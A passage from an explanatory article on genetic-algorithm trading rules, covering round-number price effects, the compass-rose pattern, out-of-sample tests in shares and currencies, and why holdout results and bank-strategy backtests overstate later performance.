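- Threshold trigger: some investors decide in advance to buy if the price falls to $7.
- Undercutting: many sellers leave orders at $7.00, another seller gets ahead of them by asking $6.99, and the next buyer takes that offer.

Bhattacharya and colleagues looked for a burst of buying when the ask falls exactly to a whole dollar, such as $7.00, because undercutting can't explain one. After the ask fell to a whole dollar, the median ratio of buys to sells was 29 percentage points higher than after a fall to an ordinary nickel. When the ask fell past the whole dollar, the difference was only 7 points. They concluded that investors react to round numbers, but that undercutting produces most of the usual imbalance at .99 and .01.

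Investors who bought just below round numbers or sold just above them did unusually badly over the next 24 hours. Bhattacharya and colleagues put the total loss at about $813 million a year, the average of two rough estimates of $606 million and $1,021 million. They warned that such abnormal returns do not imply a profit after trading costs. Among other things, they advised investors not to leave limit orders on round numbers and to choose less round prices at which to act.

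Zhang (2023), in *Limit Order Clustering and Stock Price Movements*, turned the effect into a daily trading rule. Zhang sorted all American shares from 1963 to 2021 by the first digit after the decimal point in their closing price, then averaged each group's returns on the next day.

| First digit after the point | Next-day return (basis points) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.7 |
| 1 | 13.5 |
| 2 | 11.3 |
| 3 | 6.7 |
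| 4 | −4.3 |
| 5 | 10.5 |
| 6 | 9.1 |
| 7 | 6.2 |
| 8 | 0.3 |
| 9 | −11.1 |

A share that closes at $6.10 has many buy orders just below it, at $6.00, which makes a fall less likely. One that closes at $5.90 has many sell orders just above it, at $6.00. Buying shares whose closing prices end in .1 and betting against those whose prices end in .9 earned 24.6 basis points a day before costs, or 61% a year.

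Trading costs wipe out this profit for an ordinary investor. If both groups change completely each day, the strategy needs four trades to earn its 24.6 basis points, so it loses money once a trade costs more than about 0.06%. The lowest cost Allen and Karjalainen assumed was 0.1%. The effect was strongest in shares under $10, at 34.3 basis points, but with a one-cent gap between bid and ask on a $5 share, the four trades would cost 40 basis points. Weighted by company size, the effect from 2001 to 2021 was only 3 basis points. As with the undercutting, those likely to benefit are traders who would be placing orders anyway and can allow for the effect when choosing their prices.

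Zhang's table also shows that a parity rule would miss the differences between individual digits, because the average return is 5.2 basis points for the five odd digits and 5.8 for the five even ones. The digits 1 and 9 are both odd, and their effects nearly cancel. The same happens with prices ending in .01 and .99, and with ⅛ and ⅞.

To exploit a round-number effect, a rule must test which side of a round number the price is on. In a language with a modulo operator, it can do this by taking the price in cents modulo 100. The same operator makes the worthless parity rule easy to write. Removing it to prevent flukes would therefore also remove a real effect from the search, though not one that most investors could trade.

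### A real pattern that predicts nothing

A feature can also reveal a real pattern that has no predictive value. Crack and Ledoit (1996), in *Robust Structure Without Predictability*, plotted each day's return on a share against the next day's. With 30 years of data for the timber company Weyerhaeuser, the points formed lines spreading out from the centre, like a compass rose. They found the same pattern in every share they examined.

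The pattern comes from the fixed steps in which prices move. Say that a step is *h* dollars, the price is about *P*, and the share moves *n* steps today and *m* steps tomorrow. The two returns are roughly *nh/P* and *mh/P*, so

tomorrow's return ÷ today's return ≈ *m/n*

A rise of one step followed by a rise of two puts a point on the line with slope 2, whatever the price. Most daily moves are only a few steps, so the slope is usually a simple fraction and the points collect on a few lines. As the price changes over the years, points with the same step counts land at different distances from the centre and fill in the line.

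The price steps that produce a compass rose need not be the exchange's official minimum. The exchange allowed steps of an eighth of a dollar, but Berkshire Hathaway shares, which then cost around $20,000, typically moved by a few steps of $25 a day and showed a clear compass rose. Gold did not, because its usual daily move covered many of its five-cent steps.

A trader who knows that tomorrow's move will be a whole number of steps still doesn't know whether it will be up or down. Crack and Ledoit also found the compass rose in simulated random walks rounded to eighths, where past returns contain no information about future ones. They noted that the same plot could also contain other patterns that are predictable. The compass rose has a known cause and keeps appearing in new data, but it gives a trader nothing to act on.

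The compass rose, a pattern created by price steps, is a particular problem for methods that reward structure instead of profit. Crack and Ledoit warned that price steps might cause a standard test for chaos to give a false positive. A trading rule's fitness score avoids that error because trading on the compass rose earns nothing on average.

### Does a good explanation help?

The argument for a plausibility filter is that a genetic algorithm treats parity and company earnings alike, as columns of numbers. Leinweber wanted a rule to make economic sense before he trusted its statistics, and he rejected the evolved pair of lagged averages for that kind of reason. Smith (2019), in *Be Wary of Black-Box Trading Algorithms*, argues that computers are excellent at finding patterns but useless at judging whether those patterns mean anything.

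Smith used 100 randomly generated variables to predict the daily level of the S&P 500 in 2016. A program fitted 9,900 models with two variables each, and the best model's correlation with the index was 0.93 in 2016 and −0.54 in 2017. Smith first asks the reader to imagine that the model's two variables are temperatures in an Australian town and a small town in Montana. A person would dismiss that model at once, but the program has no basis for rejecting it.

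The high correlations in this example are somewhat easier to produce than they look. The average across all the models in 2016 was 0.73, whereas two columns of independent random numbers would typically have a correlation below 0.1 over a year of daily data. Smith's variables must therefore have drifted over time, as butter production and the S&P 500 did. But the basic argument holds, because the search could not detect that the variables were meaningless.

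Smith also cites a 2016 contest in which programs had to work out what "it" referred to in sentences such as "I can't cut that tree down with that axe; it is too small." The best program got 58% right, compared with 44% for guessing. That evidence is out of date because language models now handle such sentences easily. They can also write a convincing reason for almost any trading rule (discussed in a later section).

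People are also good at finding explanations for a rule after the fact, and this is the main weakness of the filter. Someone who had evolved the parity rule on simulated prices could cite Harris's work to argue that traders prefer even prices, so an even close shows that buyers are active and the share should rise. The argument sounds reasonable and the research on clustering is sound, but the rule still fits only noise.

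Experts can also take an implausible signal seriously when the statistics look good enough. The sportswriter Leonard Koppett jokingly proposed that the Super Bowl winner predicts the stock market. Smith recounts that two finance professors later published a paper in a leading journal that treated the relationship as potentially profitable, while admitting that the theory behind it was "not obvious".

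Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022), in *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, tested how much expert explanations add. To compare with about 200 published predictors of which shares would outperform, such as a company's recent investment, they built some 29,000 accounting ratios by mechanically dividing one item, or its yearly change, by another. For each predictor, they kept the ratios whose returns had a t-statistic (the average return divided by its standard error) above 2 over the years used in the published study. Roughly one worthless ratio in 20 would pass this test by luck, counting bets in either direction.

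They then scaled every predictor to earn 1% a month in its original period and measured its return afterwards. The published predictors kept 53% of their return and the mined ratios kept 51%, a difference of 0.02 percentage points a month. If the mined ratios had all been worthless, they would have kept almost none of it.

Predictors that their discoverers had explained as a reward for taking risk, and the few backed by a formal economic model, did no better than the mined ratios and if anything did worse. Using only data from 1963 to 1980, the mechanical search also found the same themes that researchers published in later decades, including investment, share issuance and inventory growth.

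This is strong evidence against trusting a rule just because experts have explained it, but weaker evidence for letting a genetic algorithm use any feature. Chen and colleagues limited their search to company accounts and market values, which excluded features such as the letters in a ticker symbol or the digits of a price. This was a kind of plausibility filter, applied before the search began. They also kept every ratio that met a fairly low threshold, and luck plays a much larger role when a search keeps only the best result. Finally, each of their predictors drew on a large group of companies, which averages out much of the noise that affects a rule for a single share or index.

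An explanation is more convincing when it leads to a new prediction that could turn out wrong. If waiting orders at round numbers cause the gap between prices ending in .1 and .9, the gap should be larger for shares whose prices cluster more. Zhang found 31.2 basis points for the shares with the most clustering in the previous year and 19.9 for those with the least. The gap should also nearly disappear in exchange-traded funds, because a fund's value depends on the shares it holds and not on orders for the fund itself. The gap was 2 basis points in these funds, compared with about 20 for individual shares over the same period.

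## How have evolved trading rules done on data they had not seen?

The most direct test of an evolved rule is whether it makes money on prices that the search never used. Researchers have run this test on shares, currencies and commodities since the 1990s. On shares, evolved rules have mostly shown a slight ability to forecast but no profit after trading costs. On currencies, they made money for about 15 years, and then most of the profit disappeared. A few results look better, but how much they mean depends on how many versions the researchers tried, what trading costs they assumed, and what they compared the rules with.

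### Forecasts without profits

Allen and Karjalainen ran their search ten times on each of ten training periods. At trading costs of 0.25%, 89 of the 100 runs produced a rule that beat the S&P 500 in its two-year selection period. They then tested these rules on all the later years up to 1995. For nine of the ten training periods, the rules earned less on average than holding the index. The average shortfall was about 2% a year, and only 17 of the 89 rules beat the index.

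These nine failures are weaker evidence than nine independent ones would be, because every test ends in 1995 and includes all the years from 1981. But Allen and Karjalainen reported the average of all their rules, so the result doesn't depend on picking a lucky one.

Trading costs account for most of the shortfall. In their formula a trade is a purchase and a later sale, so it costs twice the one-way rate. Multiplying that by the number of trades gives a rough idea of how the rules would have done if trading were free:

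| Cost of each purchase or sale | Trades a year | Lead over the index | Costs a year | Lead before costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 18 | −1.0% | 3.6% | +2.6% |
| 0.25% | 3.8 | −2.1% | 1.9% | −0.2% |
| 0.5% | 1.4 | −2.4% | 1.4% | −1.0% |

When trading costs were low, the search found rules that could forecast the index, but trading on those forecasts cost more than it earned.

Most of this forecasting ability came from *serial correlation*, the index's tendency to rise the day after a rise and fall the day after a fall. To check this, Allen and Karjalainen took the best rules and delayed each one's trades by a day. For rules evolved with trading costs of 0.25%, the index had returned 0.07 percentage points more on days when the rules were in the market than on days when they were out. With the delay, this gap shrank to 0.02 points, and for rules evolved with costs of 0.1%, the gap vanished.

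Serial correlation in an index is real but hard to trade on. Pereira (1999), in *Forecasting Ability But No Profitability*, attributes the correlation to small shares that seldom trade. If good news arrives in the afternoon and a small company's shares last traded in the morning, the closing index still contains the morning price. That price catches up the next day, so the index rises twice on the same news. In a backtest, the rule buys the whole index at the first day's close, including shares at out-of-date prices that nobody was offering. The bid-ask bounce causes a similar error for single shares.

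Results can depend heavily on the choice of years. In an earlier draft of the study, from 1995, Allen and Karjalainen reported that rules evolved on 1963–69 data beat buy-and-hold from 1970 to 1989, even after costs, while rules from other training periods did not. The published version has no run on exactly those years, but its rules from 1964–70 trailed the index by 3.9% a year.

### The trouble with buy-and-hold

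All these figures compare a rule with holding the index throughout. Since a rule can differ from that benchmark only on its days out of the market, it can win or lose without any skill. Suppose a rule is out on a fraction *f* of days, chosen at random. Its expected lead over buy-and-hold is

lead = *f* × (interest rate − index return) − trading costs

Allen and Karjalainen's rules were out of the market on about 43% of days. If Treasury bills pay 4% and the index gains 10% in a year, a random rule that is out that often falls 2.6 points behind buy-and-hold before costs. If the index loses 20%, the same rule finishes about 10 points ahead. A researcher who tests rules in a falling market will find that nearly any rule that is often out of the market beats buy-and-hold.

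The same problem affects the search when buy-and-hold is part of the fitness score. Two of Allen and Karjalainen's training periods, 1929–35 and 1969–75, included large falls in share prices. These falls favoured rules that stayed out of the market, and in the test years the evolved rules held the index on only about a tenth of days. They missed most of the later gains and trailed the index by 3.4% and 4.4% a year.

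The index figures also leave out dividends, which makes the rules look better than they were. An investor who is in the market 57% of the time collects only about 57% of the dividends, so each percentage point of dividend yield adds roughly 0.4 points to the true shortfall.

Pereira used a fairer benchmark, which spends the same share of time in the market as the rule but doesn't choose its days. Say the rule is in on a fraction *p* of days, and the index returns r_in on those days and r_out on the others, on average. If the interest rate is constant, interest cancels, and

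1. the rule's average daily return from the index is p·r_in;
2. the benchmark's is p times the average over all days, or p·[p·r_in + (1 − p)·r_out];
3. the difference is p(1 − p)(r_in − r_out).

Before costs, the rule can win only if the index did better on days when the rule was in the market than on days when it was out, whether the market as a whole rose or fell.

Pereira used a genetic algorithm to tune the settings of two familiar kinds of trading rule, one based on moving averages and the other on recent highs and lows. The rules traded an index of more than 300 Australian shares, and the algorithm had a population of 150 and ran for up to 250 generations. Over the training years, 1982–89, the best rule of each kind returned about 36% a year, compared with 19% for the index. Those years included the crash of October 1987, when the index lost a quarter of its value in one day. Being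 out of the market that day was enough to add about 3.6 percentage points a year to a rule's return over buy-and-hold.

In the test years, 1990–97, the moving-average rule was in the market 57% of the time. The index gained an average of 0.065% on those days and 0.003% on the others. With 254 trading days a year, the formula gives a lead of 3.9% a year before costs. After costs of 0.1% per purchase or sale, Pereira reports a lead of 2.5% for this rule and 2.9% for the other.

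The moving-average rule's lead didn't last. It was 5.9% a year in 1990–91, 3.6% in 1992–93 and 2.8% in 1994–95, and in 1996–97 the rule fell 3.4% behind. Trading one day late cut its average lead over the eight years to 0.6%, and the other rule's to 0.4%. Pereira's costs also leave out stamp duty, which was then 0.15% per trade and would have come to about 2% a year if charged on both purchases and sales. Pereira concluded that the rules had some forecasting ability but were probably little or no use for making a profit.

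A rule could still be useful if it earned slightly less than the index with much less risk. The yearly returns of Allen and Karjalainen's rules had a standard deviation of 10.0%, compared with 14.7% for the index. Much of that reduction takes no skill, since a rule that held the index on a random 57% of days would have a standard deviation of about 11%. A later comment on their study, *Risk-adjusted, ex ante, optimal technical trading rules in equity markets*, found that such rules compare better with buy-and-hold when returns are adjusted for risk, but do not significantly beat it.

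### Fifteen good years in currencies

The strongest evidence in favour of evolved rules comes from the currency markets. Neely, Weller and Dittmar (1997), in *Is Technical Analysis in the Foreign Exchange Market Profitable?*, adapted Allen and Karjalainen's algorithm to six exchange rates. They trained rules on data from 1975–77 and selected among them on data from 1978–80, using the same population size of 500 rules. They collected 100 rules for each exchange rate and tested them on data from 1981 to October 1995, charging 0.05% for each switch between currencies.

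Each of these rules always called for a bet on either a rise or a fall, and Neely and colleagues compared it with leaving the money in an American overnight deposit. They rejected buy-and-hold as a benchmark because it has no clear meaning for currencies. When the mark rises against the dollar, an American holding marks gains and a German holding dollars loses by the same amount. Shares have also tended to rise over the long run, but nobody had found a reliable way to predict the long-run direction of these exchange rates.

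| Exchange rate | Average return above interest, per year | Rules out of 100 that made money |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar/mark | 6.0% | 96 |
| Mark/yen | 4.1% | 85 |
| Dollar/yen | 2.3% | 65 |
| Dollar/pound | 2.3% | 85 |
| Dollar/Swiss franc | 1.4% | 84 |
| Pound/Swiss franc | 1.0% | 89 |

The average across the six was 2.9% a year after costs. As in Allen and Karjalainen's study, the average includes all the rules, so it doesn't depend on picking the best run afterwards.

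Other checks also favoured the rules. When Neely and colleagues ran the dollar/mark rules on the other five exchange rates, the average return there rose from 2.2% to 3.8%, which would be odd if the rules had only fitted noise in the mark's history. Currencies tend to move together against the dollar, though, so these aren't five independent confirmations. They also ran a portfolio of all the dollar/mark rules on 400 artificial price histories, made by shuffling the real daily changes. Only about five of the 400 produced a return as high as the real one. Some of the rules were also simpler than they looked. One tree of 71 nodes, which earned 7.8% a year, amounted to buying marks when the lower of the last two days' rates was above the 250-day average.

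The paper's statistics overstate the case, though. Neely and colleagues gave a t-statistic of 28 for the dollar/mark rules, which would practically rule out luck if the 100 rules were independent pieces of evidence. But at least 90% of them gave the same signal most of the time. They were long the dollar during its long rise to early 1985 and short until mid-1988, so the result depends heavily on a few long trends. A typical dollar/mark rule on its own had a t-statistic of about 2. Lo's formula gives nearly the same figure, since it puts a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 over 15 years at 1.9 standard errors above zero.

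The selection period was also a poor guide to which rule to use. The dollar/mark rule with the best record in 1978–80 was one of only four that lost money afterwards. It lost 2.7% a year and traded about four times as often as the average rule.

Pereira raises a more basic objection to tests of this kind. Koza published genetic programming in 1992, so nobody could have used it to find these rules in 1981. The test shows that the prices contained a pattern, but not that traders at the time were overlooking easy profits.

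### Did the profits last?

Neely, Weller and Ulrich (2006), in *The Adaptive Markets Hypothesis*, tested the same evolved rules on data from October 1995 to June 2005. The test is unusually clean because the rules were already in print, so nobody could adjust them to suit the new data. The average return after costs fell from 2.9% a year to 0.15%, and the average Sharpe ratio fell from 0.36 to 0.02. The rules for the dollar and the mark (via the euro after 1999) still made 4.7% a year, but those for three of the six exchange rates lost money.

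The early profits may have been luck, helped along by journals that prefer surprising results, or they may have been real until traders competed them away. Neely and colleagues favour the second explanation. They argue that if the profits were luck, they should drop suddenly where the original data end, whereas competition could reduce them gradually over many years. They tested several sets of published currency rules, most of them written by people, and seldom found a sudden drop at that point. They concluded that the profits of the 1970s and 1980s were genuine.

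The data don't clearly show whether the returns of the evolved rules alone declined over time. The fitted trends were mostly close to zero, and only the decline for the mark and yen came close to statistical significance. This isn't surprising, because the returns are so noisy. By Lo's formula, the difference between two Sharpe ratios measured over 15 and 10 years has a standard error of about 0.4, so even a fall from 0.36 to 0.02 is less than one standard error.

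The history of simpler rules makes competition a more plausible explanation. A set of filters and moving averages that traders commonly used made money on four currencies from 1976 to 1990. From 1991 to 2005, its average annual return was slightly below zero, almost seven percentage points lower than in the earlier period. The evolved rules also followed trends, so it makes sense that their profits would fade too, though somewhat later.

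### Stable patterns within the day

Most currency traders close their positions by evening, so we can learn little about their methods from rules that trade every few weeks. In *Intraday Technical Trading in the Foreign Exchange Market*, Neely and Weller (1999) therefore evolved rules on half-hourly quotes from 1996 for four currencies against the dollar. They used a population of 1,000 rules, with two months of data for training, two for selection and seven for testing. For each currency, they made 25 runs at each of three levels of trading cost.

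Rules that evolved without trading costs earned between 67% and 132% a year on the test data, before costs, but they changed position about once an hour. The mark rules gained about 39% over the seven months and switched some 4,900 times. Neely and Weller consider a cost of 0.025% for each one-way trade realistic for a large institution. At that rate, each switch costs 0.05%, and 4,900 of them would cost about 245%.

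When the search included trading costs, the rules traded much less and roughly broke even at the costs an institution would pay. But many of those trades took place at night or on weekends, when few dealers are active and trading is probably more expensive. When Neely and Weller allowed trades only during the 12 busiest hours of each weekday, nearly all the remaining profit disappeared. The exception was the pound at the highest cost setting, where only ten rules qualified and they seldom traded.

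A rise in one half-hour tended to be followed by a small fall in the next, and a linear formula based on the last few prices exploited this pattern at least as well as the evolved rules did. Neely and Weller suggest that a currency dealer could use the pattern when setting quotes, since a dealer earns the gap between buying and selling prices instead of paying it. The pattern was real and held up on unseen data, but it was worthless to most of the people who might have wanted to trade on it.

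### Rules that beat the S&P 500

Some studies do report evolved rules that beat the share market. One of the more encouraging is a master's thesis supervised by Lee Becker, Seshadri (2003), in *Comprehensibility, Overfitting and Co-Evolution in Genetic Programming for Technical Trading Rules*. Seshadri evolved rules on monthly S&P 500 prices from 1960 to 1990 and tested them on 1991–2002, with a population of 150 and a fairly high trading cost of 0.5%. An investor who put $1,000 into the index at the start of the test would have finished with $2,638, not counting dividends. Seshadri tried six versions of the search, with ten runs each:

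| Version of the search | Average final value | Runs that beat the index |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness is total return | $2,141 | 2 of 10 |
| The same, with a penalty for large trees | $2,812 | 6 of 10 |
| Fitness counts the good years | $2,977 | 8 of 10 |
| Separate buying and selling rules, evolved in fixed pairs | $3,142 | 10 of 10 |
| Separate rules, scored with five random partners | $3,016 | 9 of 10 |
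| Separate rules, scored with the five best partners | $2,843 | 7 of 10 |

The plain version, which had no penalty for size, clearly overfitted. Its rules averaged $17,126 on the training data, about three times as much as the index, but did worse than the index in the test. The largest rule had 967 nodes, more than two for each of the 372 months it was fitted to. With the size penalty, which a later section discusses, the rules beat the index in the test.

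The paired rules beat buy-and-hold in all ten runs, by an average of about 1.6 percentage points a year. Seshadri took this as a sign that markets may be less efficient than people think. But the index fell by about 40% in the last three years of the test period, and buy-and-hold is easy to beat when prices fall. A rule that avoided about a third of that fall would have gained the same lead, even if it only matched the index in the other nine years. A benchmark like Pereira's, with the same amount of time in the market, would have shown how much of the lead came from good timing.

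The runs were not independent either. In the version with the size penalty, four of the six winners have the same size, training result and test result, so they are almost certainly the same rule. That rule is a single comparison between two indicators. Seshadri counts about 156 comparisons of the main kind, few enough to check one by one without evolution. Seshadri reports that the paired rules beat the index with 99% significance, but ten runs tested on the same 12 years are not ten separate pieces of evidence. The same problem applies to Neely and colleagues' 100 rules for the mark.

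Seshadri also used the test data to improve the design. He saw that some rules did worse in the test as they did better in training, so he proposed the fitness score that counts good years and tried it on the same test period. By then, the years 1991–2002 were not entirely new to the search, because results from those years had influenced the choice of fitness score.

Researchers may often test new versions of a method on the same data. Chen and Navet observe that studies of evolved trading strategies typically end with inconclusive results and a suggestion that further improvements are possible. Each improvement then needs a test, but the S&P 500 price history available for testing is limited.

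### How much can hindsight add?

Trying more markets, like trying more designs, raises the chance that some rules will look profitable by luck. Roberts (2005), in *Technical analysis and genetic programming*, evolved rules for 24 futures markets and found profitable ones in only two. A paper that reported only those two markets would have made the method look successful. If worthless rules had a one-in-20 chance of looking profitable in each market, and the markets were independent, they would look profitable in two or more of the 24 markets about a third of the time.

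Jacquier and Yao (2002), in *Evaluating Dynamic Trading Strategies*, used genetic algorithms differently, to estimate how much data snooping inflates the apparent performance of technical rules. A thorough search of past prices shows how good a rule can look in hindsight, which an investor at the time did not have.

Jacquier and Yao studied daily share prices and exchange rates. Over very long samples, they found strong evidence that technical rules could forecast prices and weaker evidence that they were profitable. Over periods of less than ten years, which is as long as most investors would wait, the rules did not consistently beat buy-and-hold. Data-snooping bias over these periods was also so large that no true profit remained. They add that even sophisticated algorithms would not have made money over the previous 20 years.

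This is a harsher verdict than Neely and colleagues reached on currencies, but the two conflict less than they seem to. A strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.36, the average for the evolved currency rules in their good years, would lose money in about 20% of five-year periods. The best of 1,000 independent worthless rules would have an expected Sharpe ratio of about 1.0 over ten years, nearly three times as high.

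## Why does a good result on held-out data not settle the question?

Some evolved rules have made money on prices that the search never used, as the currency rules did for 15 years. This is better evidence than a backtest on the search data, but worthless rules can also pass a holdout test. The researcher may have used the holdout too often, or it may be too short to separate skill from luck. It may also contain the same errors as the search data. Even a rule that captures a real pattern can fail later because the market has changed. In one large comparison of strategies sold by banks, the median Sharpe ratio fell by about three quarters once the backtest ended and real trading began.

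### Using a holdout more than once

Suppose a researcher evolves a rule on five years of prices and tests it on the next two, where it loses money. The researcher changes the fitness score, runs the search again and tests the new rule on the same two years. After enough attempts, a rule passes. The algorithm did not use the held-out years, but the researcher used them to decide which rule to keep, so they have become part of the search data.

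Lo's formula gives a standard error of 0.71 for a worthless rule's Sharpe ratio over two years. The best of 20 independent worthless rules will therefore have a holdout Sharpe ratio of about 1.3 on average, and the chance that at least one exceeds 1 is about 80%.

A genetic algorithm can produce many candidate rules without any change to its design. Each run starts from a different random population and can return a different rule, so 20 runs supply 20 candidates. These usually overlap, as Neely and colleagues' currency rules did. Changing the features or the fitness score produces more varied rules, which have more chances to pass the held-out test by luck.

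Requiring every rule to do well in both periods doesn't solve the problem. About one worthless rule in 80 shows a Sharpe ratio above 1 over five years, and about one in 13 does so over two. The two results are independent for a worthless rule, so about one in 1,000 passes both tests. A search through 25,500 independent worthless rules would find about 25 that pass both. In effect, the search now uses all seven years of data, which helps a little but leaves no holdout.

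Witzany (2021) likewise warns in *A Bayesian Approach to Measurement of Backtest Overfitting* that out-of-sample backtests become unreliable when researchers use the results to select strategies. Seshadri's redesign of the fitness score after seeing test results is a mild case of this. A researcher who tests only once can have the same problem if the design comes from earlier papers that tested many versions on the same S&P 500 history.

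### How little two years can show

Even a holdout used only once has low *power*, which is the chance that a test detects an effect that exists. Say we accept a rule only if its holdout Sharpe ratio is at least two standard errors above zero. Over *T* years the standard error is about 1/√T, so a rule whose true Sharpe ratio is *S* passes with probability

Z(S√T − 2)

where Z(x) is the chance that a standard normal draw falls below *x*.

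| Years of holdout | Sharpe ratio needed | Worthless rule passes | Rule with true ratio 0.5 passes | Rule with true ratio 1.0 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41 | 2% | 10% | 28% |
| 5 | 0.89 | 2% | 19% | 59% |
| 10 | 0.63 | 2% | 34% | 88% |
| 16 | 0.50 | 2% | 50% | 98% |
| 32 | 0.35 | 2% | 80% | over 99% |

A rule with a true ratio of 0.5 has only an even chance of passing with the 16 years of data calculated earlier. It would need 32 years of data to have an 80% chance.

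The chance that a passing rule is good also depends on how many good rules there were to begin with. Imagine 1,000 evolved rules, of which 50 have a true ratio of 0.5 and the rest are worthless. On a two-year holdout, about five of the good rules and 22 of the worthless ones pass, so more than 80% of the rules that pass are worthless. If a rule only has to make some profit to pass, 38 good ones and 475 worthless ones do. Good rules make up 7% of that group, compared with 5% of the original 1,000, so a profit over two years is almost no evidence that a rule is good.

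The five good rules will also perform worse after the holdout, because to pass, each had to show a ratio of at least 1.41, nearly three times its true value. We should therefore expect a drop in performance even if a rule is real and nobody made a mistake.

### Leaks

A backtest has a *look-ahead* error if it uses information that a trader would not have had at the time. Company accounts are a common source. For example, a database may list a company's 2024 profit under 31 December 2024, even though the company didn't announce it until March 2025. A rule that buys profitable companies on 1 January would then use profits that had not yet been announced. The holdout won't reveal this error, because the database has the wrong dates there too.

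In *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, Falck, Rej and Thesmar (2021) rebuilt 72 published stock-picking strategies. They assumed that companies' annual accounts became available four months after the end of the financial year, which is often more cautious than what the original studies assumed. Twelve strategies had a Sharpe ratio below 0.3 even over the years covered by the original studies. Hidden look-ahead is one possible reason, along with missing data and details that the original papers left out.

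Information can also leak between the training and holdout periods. If the search scores each signal by the return over the next 20 days, the scores for the last 20 training days depend on holdout prices. A 20-day gap between the periods prevents this. *AlgoXpert Alpha Research Framework* (2026), by the founder of AlgoXpert, warns that indicators and open positions can also carry over. On the first day of the holdout, a 250-day average consists almost entirely of training prices. This isn't look-ahead, because a trader would know those prices. But if a trend from the training years continues into the holdout, the first months of the test partly repeat those years.

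Companies missing from the database cause larger errors. Suppose 100 shares each lose half their value, then 80 gain 30% and 20 become worthless. A rule that buys all 100 after the fall earns 4% on average. If the database covers only companies that still exist, the same rule appears to earn 30% in both the training years and the holdout.

A researcher's memory can also leak information from the holdout into the rule. Anyone designing a rule today knows that share prices crashed in 2008. If they include a measure of volatility because it would have helped then, a holdout that covers 2008 is no longer a fair test. A later section discusses the same problem with language models.

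### One simulator for both periods

A backtest has to assume what each trade costs and whether the order would have gone through. Researchers normally use the same simulator for training and held-out data, so a wrong assumption inflates both results.

For example, if a rule trades 100 times a year and each trade costs 0.15%, but the simulator deducts only 0.05%, the backtest overstates the rule's return by 10 percentage points a year. If the rule's returns have an annual standard deviation of 10%, this adds 1.0 to its Sharpe ratio in both the training and held-out periods. Luck tends to average out over a longer test, but this error doesn't, so a longer holdout makes the false profit look more certain.

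A genetic algorithm also tends to find errors in the simulator, because its fitness score is simulated profit. If the simulator overstates the profit from trades at night, rules that trade at night will score higher and become parents more often. A simulator may also assume that a limit order to buy at $30 is filled whenever the price touches $30. In a real market, other orders may be ahead of it in the queue, and it is most certain to be filled when the price keeps falling through $30, which is when the buyer would rather not have bought.

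*Paper trading*, in which a program makes imaginary trades on live prices, avoids look-ahead because future prices are not yet known, but it still depends on the simulator's assumptions. *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?* (2026) compared the same trading methods in backtests, in paper trading and with real money. Paper-trading results were closer to the real ones than backtests were, especially for the Sharpe ratio, but paper and real results still differed when the methods traded over the same period. Costs, delays and unfilled orders are more likely explanations for that gap than overfitting or market changes, because both versions faced the same market. With real money, the methods did not keep beating the market.

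### Patterns that stop working

A holdout is always in the past, so a rule can pass and then stop working, as most of the evolved currency rules did.

This makes the problem of low power worse. Suppose a real pattern gives a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 for ten years, until traders remove it. Over a 16-year holdout covering those ten years and the next six, a rule that trades the pattern averages only about 0.3 and has less than a one-in-four chance of passing. Even if it passes, it stopped working six years ago. A shorter holdout would be more up to date, but more rules would pass it by luck.

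### How much performance disappears

Quantopian's website let anyone write and backtest trading algorithms. In *All that glitters is not gold*, Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues (2016) studied 888 of these algorithms, each with at least six months of results on data from after its development. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance.

That figure alone doesn't prove overfitting, because a six-month Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even a backtest that measured them exactly would explain only about 11% of the variation in six-month results. But Wiecki and colleagues also found that the gap between backtest and later performance was larger for algorithms whose developers had run more backtests. Overfitting would produce this pattern, whereas bad luck after the backtests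 shouldn't depend on how many were run.

Professional strategies also do much worse after launch than in backtests. Banks sell ready-made trading strategies to large investors and advertise them with backtests. Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez compared the backtests of 215 such strategies, from 15 investment banks, with their later performance. The median Sharpe ratio fell from 1.20 to 0.31, according to LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*. Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017) reports that the backtests covered 10.7 years on average and the live records 4.6 years. It also reports that only 18 strategies did better than their backtests, and 65 had a negative Sharpe ratio after launch.

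Luck can't explain a fall of this size across the whole group. Over 4.6 years, the standard error of a strategy's Sharpe ratio is about 0.47. If all 215 strategies had a true ratio of 1.20, only about one would have shown a negative ratio. If they all had a true ratio of 0.31, about 55 would have, which is close to the 65 that did. These estimates are rough because many of the strategies gain and lose at the same time.

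The 2008 crash doesn't explain much of the fall either. When Suhonen and colleagues looked only at the three years before and after each launch, the median drop was still 62%, compared with 72% over the full records. The most complex strategies lost about 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest ones. This is consistent with overfitting, because a complex strategy has more settings to adjust.

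Counting only strategies still on sale understates how much performance falls after launch. According to *Banks shelving alternative beta products at increasing pace*, Sharpe ratios fell by 90% after launch for strategies the banks had withdrawn, and by 73% for those still available. But the strategies weren't all worthless. CXO Advisory describes a later study of 349 bank strategies, including discontinued ones, in which a portfolio of all of them had a Sharpe ratio of 0.88 before costs from 2008 to 2017, though it earned only 0.80% a year above interest.

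*Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (Liu, 2026) uses a much larger sample of 1,726 strategies from ten institutions. The asset manager where Liu works supplied the data. Liu rescaled each strategy to a volatility of 10% a year to make them comparable. Before trading costs, the strategies returned an average of 4.1% above interest in the 12 months before launch and 1.0% in the 12 months after. The data exclude strategies that a bank tested but never launched.

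An extra percentage point of return before launch predicted only 0.14 points after it. This link would be weak even without overfitting, because a one-year Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1. If true ratios varied between strategies with a standard deviation of 0.4, noise alone would produce a figure of about 0.14. The fall in the average return is stronger evidence of overfitting.

Part of that fall may be due to when banks choose to launch. Liu sorted the strategies by how well others of the same type had done in the year before launch, relative to their long-run average. After launch, returns rose by about 0.8 points in the group that followed the weakest periods and fell by roughly 3.5 to 4.5 points in the two groups that followed the strongest. If banks tend to launch a strategy after its type has done well, returns can fall back to normal even if nobody fitted noise.

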